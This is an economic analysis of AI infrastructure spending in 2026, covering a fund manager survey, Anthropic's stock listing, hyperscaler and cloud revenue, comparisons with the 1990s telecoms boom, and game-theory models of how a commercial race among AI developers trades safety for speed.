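Bank of America ran its November survey from the 6th to the 12th, shortly after these results and the American midterm elections. A total of 169 managers, responsible for $461 billion, answered its main questions.

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to cut capital expenditure within six months | 30% | 52% |
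| Name an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets | 23% | 34% |
| Average share of funds held in cash | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A manager is overweight in technology if technology makes up more of the fund than of its benchmark, usually an index. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. It fell from 37% to 12%, but these are percentages of managers, not the share of their funds held in technology. The 25-point fall is the largest in one month since June 2006.

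*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% of the managers most wanted companies to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020. Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 42% preferred companies to strengthen their balance sheets and 33% wanted them to pay more to shareholders. The question covered companies in general, not just hyperscalers. But 38% named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely place for a crisis in the credit markets to start, the most common answer.

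EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) quotes Michael Hartnett, the strategist who runs the survey, as writing "Euphoria on boom & AI over." The survey answers fit that, but managers were still overweight technology on balance. They also held very little cash, and only 3% expected a recession. Global technology funds took in $2.6 billion in the week to November 11. Managers mostly seem to have moved from one kind of share to another.

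Managers who fear trailing the index might retreat partway like this. They can cut a large bet on technology to near its weight in the index without risking their jobs, but they can't safely go far below it. Hartnett noted that in the past the best time to buy technology shares had come after managers became underweight, which they had not yet done. But managers who simply found the shares a little less attractive would also have cut their holdings a little. The published results don't show whether the managers who thought companies were overinvesting were the same ones who stayed overweight.

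"Technology" may not mean the companies doing most of the spending, either. The usual classification of shares puts Alphabet and Meta in communications and Amazon in consumer goods and services, so a manager could cut holdings in chip makers and software firms and keep all three. Chip makers' shares did fall, with the main American semiconductor index down 27% between early October and November 16.

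Managers had reasons besides AI's returns to change their minds in a single month. Some worried that politicians would restrict data centres after the elections. The fall in semiconductor shares may also have influenced their answers as much as their doubts influenced the shares. And the survey could help investors act together, in the way Abreu and Brunnermeier describe. A sceptic who sees that half her competitors expect a cut may decide she can no longer wait.

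### Anthropic's listing in the same week

Bank of America published the survey on Tuesday, November 17. The next day, Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, above its suggested range of $70 to $78. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). On Thursday the shares rose by as much as 34% before closing at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*).

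Reports of Anthropic's value differ. Krudy gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, but Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion at the higher price of $97. The first figure implies about 18.1 billion shares and the second about 13.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for staff and for holders of its convertible notes. On the larger count, Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion at the offer price to about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day. On the smaller count, it rose from about $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

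The sale is good evidence that investors would still fund a frontier lab despite large losses, but it required far fewer believers than the valuation suggests. Anthropic sold only 5% to 7% of the company, depending on the count. The keenest buyers set the price, and sceptics who stayed away had no effect on it. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Until then, investors had few ways to own part of a leading lab through a stock exchange. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

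So the survey and the listing are consistent. A manager could believe that hyperscalers were spending too much and still want shares in a lab that benefits from the cheap computing power they build. She could have sold shares in chip makers to buy shares in Anthropic. She might also have bought because she expected the company to join the main indexes, which would make not owning it risky for her.

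### Who can stop the spending

Outside shareholders at several of these companies couldn't stop the spending even if they all agreed. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but holds a majority of its votes, so he can decide alone whether to risk $100 billion, and he would bear less than $15 billion of the loss if the money were wasted. That is still enough to give him reason to be careful, but he can give more weight to Meta's position than other owners would. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through a special class of shares, and Anthropic's co-founders are in a similar situation.

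At Amazon and Microsoft, the board could order a cut in spending, and shareholders could replace directors who refused. But the directors face the same choice as the executives, and many shareholders own the stock only because it is in an index. An unhappy investor can sell more easily than force a cut.

Investors who sell a hyperscaler's shares put only limited pressure on the company, even when the price falls by a record amount. Before the fall in October, Alphabet could have repeated June's $84.8 billion share sale by selling about 2.2% of the company. Afterwards, it would have had to sell about 2.5%. The larger sale would dilute existing owners more, but it would not stop a company from building.

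Buyers of new shares have much more power over the labs. If investors refused to buy new OpenAI shares, its losses would force it to cut spending or find a lender within months. But the most cautious investors have little power, because OpenAI needs only enough willing buyers, and if one large fund refuses, another can take its place.

Lenders may lose patience first, because they gain nothing extra if AI does spectacularly well. Suppose, at the fund manager's odds, that a lender to an AI company gets its money back with interest if AI shares rise, but recovers only 70% of the loan if they fall. If the lender can earn 5% safely elsewhere, it would have to charge 70% interest to do as well on average. The manager holds AI shares at these odds because she fears missing a 60% gain, but the lender has no such gain to miss. However, bond fund managers also have benchmarks, and hyperscalers' bonds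 make up a larger share of them as the companies' debts grow.

Borrowing has already become harder for neoclouds such as CoreWeave. In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital expenditure from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) attributes the cut to high interest rates, weaker credit markets and trouble with permits and construction. The cut averages about $129 billion a year, which is large for neoclouds but much less than the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast for Amazon by only 2% and for Microsoft by 11%.

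Even neoclouds can still find investors to buy their shares. CoreWeave's shares fell with those of its competitors on December 7 after the forecast came out. On the same day, the company announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion, after investing $1 billion in April.

These are changes in analysts' forecasts. 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026) stresses that the companies had not made the cuts, and as of December 8 no hyperscaler appears to have announced a cut in response to investors losing patience. Microsoft's small cut came from late deliveries. Bloomberg Intelligence still expects combined spending by hyperscalers and neoclouds to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. Alphabet has promised more detail about its spending when it reports its fourth-quarter results. The six months within which some managers expected a hyperscaler to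 announce a cut end in May 2027.

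## Other explanations for the spending

Companies may be building so many data centres simply because customers are paying to use them. If so, fear of being left behind isn't needed to explain the spending. Other possible causes include the need to defend existing profits, sincere belief in very powerful AI, tax breaks, low-cost capital, executives' desire for larger companies and encouragement from governments. Several of these could be true at once, so it is useful to ask how much companies would still spend if none of them worried about rivals.

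### Customers who are already paying

If current demand explains the spending, new capacity should fill quickly, and companies should build less only when orders fall or suppliers can't deliver. Events in the third quarter of 2026 fit this well.

| $ billion | Revenue | Growth in a year | Orders not yet delivered | Same orders a year earlier | Anthropic's minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
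| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 46.0 | 39% | 578 | 200 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 677 | 392 | 44.9 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 514 | 106 | 121.3 |

The sales figures come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. S&P Global (2025) gives the earlier orders for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's orders cover all its commercial products, not just Azure. Google's orders are as of the end of June and come from Tunguz's *google cloud hyperscaler to hardware*. Some of Google's growth came from selling its AI chips to outside customers.

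Microsoft's lower spending is also consistent with strong demand, since it came from late deliveries. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Fast-growing sales don't show that the equipment pays for itself, though. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple condition that a company has to meet each year:

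AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Amazon doesn't publish every figure needed to calculate its return, so this is a rough estimate. It spent about $116 billion on property and equipment across all its businesses in the year to September 2025. A year later, AWS's annualized operating profit was $25 billion higher, an increase equal to about 22% of that spending. This looks like a good return, since the profit is after depreciation. If the equipment lasted three years instead of six, however, about $19 billion a year of extra depreciation would cut the return to 5%. The comparison is also loose because some of the money went on warehouses and some of the profit came from newer servers. Still, it doesn't suggest that Amazon needed fear to justify what it built in 2025.

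Demand is a weaker explanation for the companies' planned spending. Tunguz reports that just over half of Google Cloud's orders should turn into revenue within 24 months. That is about $130 billion a year, only slightly more than Google Cloud's current annual sales rate of $123 billion. Many customers pay without signing long contracts, so sales will probably grow much faster than the orders imply, but Alphabet is still building for customers who haven't yet committed.

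Meta fits this explanation least well. Its spending has also risen steeply, though it has no cloud customers and AI has so far earned it money mainly by improving its advertising.

### How much of the demand comes from two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a larger share of the major cloud providers' order backlog than of their current sales. According to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, The Information reported that contracts involving the two labs made up more than half of the providers' $2 trillion backlog.

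Tunguz estimates in *microsoft resells the frontier* that OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion in orders Microsoft added in the year to June 2026. Hood said that without OpenAI, the backlog grew 25%. It then stayed almost flat from June to September.

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) puts the figure for the year to June at $24.1 billion, including a share of OpenAI's own sales. If the quarterly amount grew at a steady rate, it was about $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting all of OpenAI's payments from Azure's sales in both quarters lowers Azure's growth from 48% to about 27%. Azure's growth without OpenAI was probably higher than that, because not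 everything OpenAI pays is for Azure.

MZ (2026), a blogger who spent nine years signing large Azure contracts at Microsoft, thought it implausible that two labs could distort so big a business. The sales figures partly support this. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together sold about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure was $9.9 billion, some of which went to other suppliers. Adding Microsoft's $10 billion from OpenAI gives a total equal to about half of the growth. The two amounts' real share of the growth is smaller because both labs were also spending the year before, although OpenAI's purchases from Amazon and Google would add to it.

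Investors seem to think the suppliers depend heavily on OpenAI. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, not $70 billion, the figure then circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6% (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). The difference came from how people had counted sales through partners, not from lost customers.

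Whether the labs' demand is real depends on who ends up paying for it. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore owed one supplier more than all its customers paid it. Anthropic was in a similar position in the first half of 2025, when its computing and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 they were 58% of revenue, so its customers' payments could cover them, though not all its other costs.

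### Amazon's loop with Anthropic

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic show how money can move from a supplier to a lab and back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic. It put $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and bought $10 billion of non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. It may provide up to $15 billion more.

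In the other direction, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. If it uses less, it pays the difference. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that this contract equals about 19% of AWS's orders.

The two agreements are linked. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Amazon releases the further $15 billion in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. So Anthropic gains access to more of Amazon's money by taking more of its capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon may choose to be repaid by paying Anthropic less for its services.

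Amazon invests in Anthropic, which in turn buys computing from Amazon. Amazon can show investors Anthropic's large order as a reason to build data centers, and it records a profit when Anthropic's value rises. Such increases in value added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025.

But Amazon's money can't pay for most of what Anthropic has promised to buy. The $18 billion is 16% of the minimum, and the full $33 billion would be 30%. Anthropic's customers or other investors must supply at least $77 billion. Cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but that money comes from the businesses that use the models.

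*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the high cost of training models served mainly to make the business look hard to enter and to justify ever higher valuations. Its evidence is that Anthropic's valuation kept rising after the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that good models could cost much less. But Anthropic's sales were also rising very quickly, which is a simpler reason for investors to pay more.

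Demand explains much of the spending, but some of that demand may result from fear. If investors fund OpenAI because they are afraid of missing out, its orders to Microsoft still look like ordinary customer demand.

### Profits worth defending

An established company may spend heavily to keep a newcomer from taking profits it already has. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out this argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year. If a newcomer acquires a rival invention, competition lowers prices, and the monopolist earns 50 and the newcomer 30. The newcomer would pay up to 30 a year for the invention, but the monopolist would pay up to the 50 it would otherwise lose. The monopolist therefore outbids the newcomer, and might never use the invention.

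If the argument is right, companies with the most to lose will outspend newcomers. Those companies include Alphabet, whose search business has quarterly revenue of $63.4 billion, Microsoft, which has its office software, and Amazon, which has the largest cloud. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls the hyperscalers' spending "partly defensive", because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with labs. It adds that such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns little.

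Other parts of the prediction fail. Alphabet puts AI summaries above its own search results instead of shelving AI to protect search. The hyperscalers also finance newcomers rather than keeping them out. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, although Anthropic competes with Google's own models. No purchase could keep AI from every rival the way a patent might, so a stake in a rival may be the next best protection.

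Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when nobody knows who will succeed, an established firm may instead invest less than a newcomer, because its invention would partly replace a product that already makes money. That might help explain why OpenAI, and not Google, turned chatbots into a mass product.

The desire to defend profits is a form of the fear of being left behind, but a more limited one. A company that only wanted to protect its search business would have no reason to pay more for a share of some enormous future prize.

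### Sincere belief in powerful AI

Executives who expect AI to transform the economy might build at this pace even without rivals. If so, their spending should follow their own forecasts, and the companies whose executives expect the most from AI should spend the most relative to their size.

Belief in superintelligence fits Meta's spending better than Amazon's. Zuckerberg's argument for Meta starts from when superintelligence might arrive. Amazon has the largest budget of the four companies, yet Fitzgerald found that neither it nor Google mentioned superintelligence when reporting results in October 2026. Amodei expects powerful AI sooner than most people do, but he has ordered less computing power than his own forecast would support because a mistake could bankrupt Anthropic.

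Belief is also hard to separate from fear, because only someone who thinks AI will be very valuable has much reason to fear losing the race for it. The two affect the timing of spending differently. A believer without rivals would still want powerful AI, but could wait for cheaper chips.

### Taxes, cheap money, size and government

American tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of servers from taxable profit at once, instead of over several years. Congress restored this rule in July 2025. For a company that pays tax at 21%, deducting $100 at once saves $21 immediately. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, would save the same $21 more slowly, which is worth about $17.80 today at a discount rate of 9%. The rule therefore cuts the cost of a server by about 3%, far too little to explain an 84% rise in spending. It doesn't explain the timing either. *AI Adoption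 in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that the leading technology companies' capital expenditure began to climb in 2023, when Congress had already started to phase out an earlier version of the tax break.

Cheap borrowing explains even less of the spending. The American government paid about 5% to borrow for ten years in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes, several times what it paid in 2020 and 2021, when the hyperscalers were spending much less. Companies with high share prices have been able to raise money cheaply by selling shares, but those prices depend on what investors expect from AI, so they can't be an independent cause.

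Some managers like running bigger companies. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with spare cash tend to put it into poor projects instead of returning it to shareholders. If so, waste should be greatest where cash is plentiful and shareholders have little control. Meta fits that description, and so does Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes. But Jensen also expected managers to spend more carefully once they had to ask outsiders for money. Alphabet has sold shares and bonds and Amazon has used up its free cash flow, yet both plan to spend more in 2027.

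Governments have encouraged the build-out, and American companies have responded with large public pledges. Apple promised $600 billion over four years, as much as Meta, though its data-centre programme is far smaller. Such totals can include wages and purchases from suppliers, so they are a poor guide to how many servers a company will buy. Politicians may have more influence on where companies build and how quickly they get permits than on how much they spend.

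### What Apple has saved by staying out

Apple is the main exception among the largest technology companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* describes Apple's AI strategy as relatively cautious and finds no comparable jump in its spending.

In the year to September 2025, Apple spent about $13 billion on capital expenditure, or 3% of its sales. Alphabet, with slightly lower sales, spent about $91 billion in 2025, or 23%. At Alphabet's rate, Apple would have spent about $80 billion more. Instead it bought back about $90 billion of its own shares.

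Spending less has done Apple little visible harm so far. In March 2025 it postponed a promised upgrade of its assistant, Siri. In January 2026 it announced that it would base new versions on Google's Gemini models, for about $1 billion a year according to press reports. That is little more than 1% of the extra $80 billion, though the comparison makes Apple's choice look better than it was, because Alphabet's money also bought data centres that it rents to other companies. Apple also now relies on a competitor for something that may become very important to its customers. If people start to use AI agents in place of apps, Apple could lose much more than it has saved.

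Apple is a useful test of the weaker explanations. It gets the same tax deduction as Alphabet, can borrow as cheaply, has executives who control plenty of spare cash, and faces the same government. If any of these were enough to cause a spending boom, Apple should have had one.

Demand and fear would each explain why Apple has stayed out of the spending, so its case can't settle which explanation is right. Apple rents no computing power to other companies, so it has no queue of cloud customers. It also sells the phones on which people use other companies' AI, so it may have less to fear.

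### The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2001

American telephone companies built far ahead of demand in the late 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened their markets to new competitors, just as the internet was spreading. The industry's annual capital spending roughly doubled to more than $100 billion by 2000, then fell by about half within three years.

Much of the money went into fibre-optic cable. The executives who ordered it relied on a forecast that was badly wrong. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow to nearly 2,000 times its original level at WorldCom's rate, but only eight times at the rate Coffman and Odlyzko found.

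Engineers also learned to send many more signals through each strand of fibre, so the networks needed fewer strands than planned. By most estimates, less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre carried any traffic after the crash.

Shareholders lost the most. The sociologist Paul Starr put the fall in telecom companies' market value at about $2 trillion by mid-2002. Lenders lost money when Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and again when WorldCom followed in July. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their products, so they lost both sales and loans. Amazon's financing of Anthropic carries a similar risk, although Amazon has much larger profits to absorb any losses.

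The fibre itself survived, but cheap fibre helped a later generation of companies and seldom the people who had paid to lay it. An investment company owned by the Singaporean state paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, and the network operator Level 3 later bought the whole company. Google began buying unused fibre in the mid-2000s. Level 3's network now belongs to Lumen, which in 2024 signed contracts worth billions of dollars to connect AI data centres.

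AI differs from the telecoms boom in two ways. Customers are using nearly all the AI capacity, whereas most of the fibre was unused, so an AI glut may be less likely at present. But fibre stays usable in the ground for twenty years, while a chip loses most of its earning power in a few, so a glut would leave less of value behind. The buildings and power connections would keep their value better than the chips.

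The economist Gregory Sidak argued in 2003 that, during the telecoms boom, WorldCom's false traffic figures and fraudulent accounts had led its competitors to invest too much in response to growth that hadn't happened. Those competitors may have believed WorldCom and expected more customers of their own, or they may have been afraid of losing their place in the market. They would have laid the same cable for either reason, so their spending doesn't show which one drove them.

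### How to separate demand from fear

The most informative evidence would be whether a company raises its spending after a rival's announcement when its own demand hasn't changed. A researcher could collect every change in the hyperscalers' budgets and estimate:

change in a company's plan = a + b × surprise in a rival's plan + c × change in its own orders + d × news that affects everyone

The number b measures how a company reacts to its rival's spending. In an ordinary market it should be zero or negative, because the rival's new data centres will compete for the same customers and make the company's own less valuable. A clearly positive b would suggest a race.

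It is hard to tell whether rivals are copying one another, because they usually change their plans for a shared reason. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all raised their 2026 budgets between January and July. They might have been copying one another, or they might all have noticed the same surge in orders. A rival's announcement can also contain accurate information about demand, and WorldCom's competitors may have thought its announcements did.

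A better test would use setbacks that hit one company and are unrelated to demand, such as a refused permit or a late delivery. A long delay at Microsoft would let Amazon slow down if Amazon were mainly racing, but should lead it to build more if it were mainly serving customers, because some of Microsoft's customers would turn to Amazon for capacity. Board papers would be more direct evidence, especially if they compared the expected return with and without a rival's spending.

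Even a good estimate could mislead if it averaged over companies that react differently. Zhang and colleagues note that a company that falls behind may invest either more or less. If Meta invested more and a poorer lab invested less, the average reaction could be close to zero even though both were responding to rivals.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how one hyperscaler's budget responds to another's. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) comes closer than most. It regresses companies' investment growth on their "AI beta", a measure of how strongly their share prices move with AI, comparing companies within the same industry and controlling for nine other characteristics. Among companies that spent the same amount the year before, one with an AI beta one standard deviation higher has about 9.6% higher capital expenditure.

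That result shows the companies investors associate with AI are investing more, but it would look the same if they were doing so to serve customers, defend old profits or copy their rivals. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds no steady relationship between how far companies have adopted AI and the share of revenue they put into capital expenditure, probably because most of them rent AI from a few large suppliers. Because so few companies do most of the building, a researcher would have only a handful of budgets to compare, with new figures just four times a year.

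## How a commercial race raises a shared danger

If a hyperscaler builds too many data centres, its shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss, but a lab that loses control of a powerful AI system could harm its rivals, its customers and people who have never used AI. Each developer keeps the gains from speed and bears only part of the harm, so it has less reason to be careful than the public would want.

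Several models describe how self-interested developers would race under such a threat. Each assumes a level of danger rather than estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Their results differ on whether a greater danger slows the race or makes no difference to it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

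A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. At an enmity of 1, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would rather have a 20% chance of success than let the leader win. Against a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team now has something to gain from the leader's success.

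The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case in which capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is half the range in capability.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
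| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams mean more risk here because a team that cuts its safety makes disaster more likely only if it wins. If the teams know nothing about their capabilities, each team in a race of five has a one-in-five chance of winning, so a cut by one team adds less to the risk of disaster than it would in a race between two. The cut improves the team's chance of winning by just as much, so each team has more reason to make it.

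The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety, and a strong team that sees a close rival has to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results consistent with this. But adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

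Today's labs probably fit the last column best, since independent testers rank their released models and the lead changes within weeks. However, labs know less about their rivals' unreleased models. They also make many safety decisions over the years, whereas these teams make only one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a related model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

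### When the danger drops out of the decision

In Tan's preemption model, either of two players could deploy AGI first, and may do so even though it expects to lose by it. The model is about the United States and China, but the same reasoning could apply to two companies. The two players' expected payoffs are:

deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first = SπV − (1 − π)D

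V is the value of AGI that works as intended, and π is the chance that it does. D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, I is the leader's cost of deployment, and S is the follower's share of the value. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect which option is better.

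Suppose AGI is worth 40, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of working, and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 200 | −18 | −40 | 22 |
| 400 | −58 | −80 | 22 |

If neither player deployed, both would get 0. When the possible loss is 200, a player that deploys first expects to lose 18. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose 40 if its rival goes first.

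When the follower gets nothing, players deploy at a negative expected value if:

I ÷ π < V < [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

In the example, this means AGI is worth between 12.5 and 62.5. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the possible loss doubles to 400, the bottom of the range stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 112.5. The greater danger makes some deployments no longer worth the risk, but it doesn't prevent any.

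The probability of catastrophe still matters somewhat, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. If AGI had only a 20% chance of working, it would have to be worth 50, rather than 12.5, before a player would want to deploy first.

The danger can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes that its own system has an 85% chance of working, that its rival's has a 75% chance, and that a failure of either would mean a loss of 200. It expects to lose 50 if the rival goes first, but only 40, including the cost of deployment, if it goes first itself. It therefore has a reason to go first even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all presented their own companies as a safer choice than the competition, though they can't all be right that theirs is the safest.

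Tan's result depends most on the assumption that waiting doesn't lower the total risk, because if one player holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 62.5 rather than 12.5, and that threshold would rise with the harm a war would do.

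The size of the catastrophe matters again once restraint has some chance of preventing it. Suppose that if one player holds back, there is some chance the other will too, so that nobody deploys. Holding back is then better if that chance is above 55% when the possible loss is 200, but it only has to be above about 28% when the possible loss is 400.

Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, but the players compare leading and following at a single moment, so neither gains any safety by waiting. Tan further assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower got 40% of the value, players would deploy at a negative expected value only if AGI were worth between 62.5 and about 104. If the share were above about 44%, they would never do so. Customers on OpenRouter keep switching between developers, which suggests that a commercial race leaves followers a substantial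 share, at least so far. Tan's assumption about the follower is more plausible if the first AGI gives its owner lasting military or economic control.

### When a greater danger restrains developers

In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan's summary, they found that two players can cooperate stably if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, describes it as a choice facing the United States and China.

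In a simple example, two developers get 50 each if both hold back. If only one races, it takes 20 from the other. If at least one races, each also expects to lose something from a possible catastrophe. The table shows one developer's payoff.

| Expected loss from catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

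If the expected loss is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers race. If the expected loss is 30, each developer does better by holding back as long as the other does too. But if the other races, racing is still better, because it yields 20 instead of 0. Holding back and racing are therefore both stable when both developers do the same, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

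Tan's argument is about the last two columns, where the rival is already racing. Going from the first row to the second lowers both payoffs by 20, so the advantage of racing stays the same. Abraham and colleagues also consider the first two columns, where the rival is holding back and racing would create a danger that didn't exist before. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because only Abraham and colleagues' players choose before the race starts. So a danger could be great enough to prevent a race but not to stop one that has already begun.

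Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation between states a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that cooperation is achievable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and possible preemptive strikes to this model makes matters worse, but shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

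Some lab leaders talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers committed them to little, since nobody was offering such an agreement.

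Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing. In deciding whether to continue, each firm compares the percentage by which advancing would raise its profits with the chance of losing everything.

Suppose two firms are level and advancing raises each firm's profits at a rate of 80% a year. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends within 3.5 years. By then, a firm would want to stop if its rival had, so either can stop knowing the other will follow. A greater danger shortens this race. If the risk started at 40% a year, the race would end within 1.7 years.

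If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become a stable outcome, because a firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival follows. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice. But that example assumes a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, which gives the firms an unusually strong reason to stop.

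Distrust is more damaging in that example. Suppose noticing takes two years on average and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop. If each firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop below about 9%, both race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

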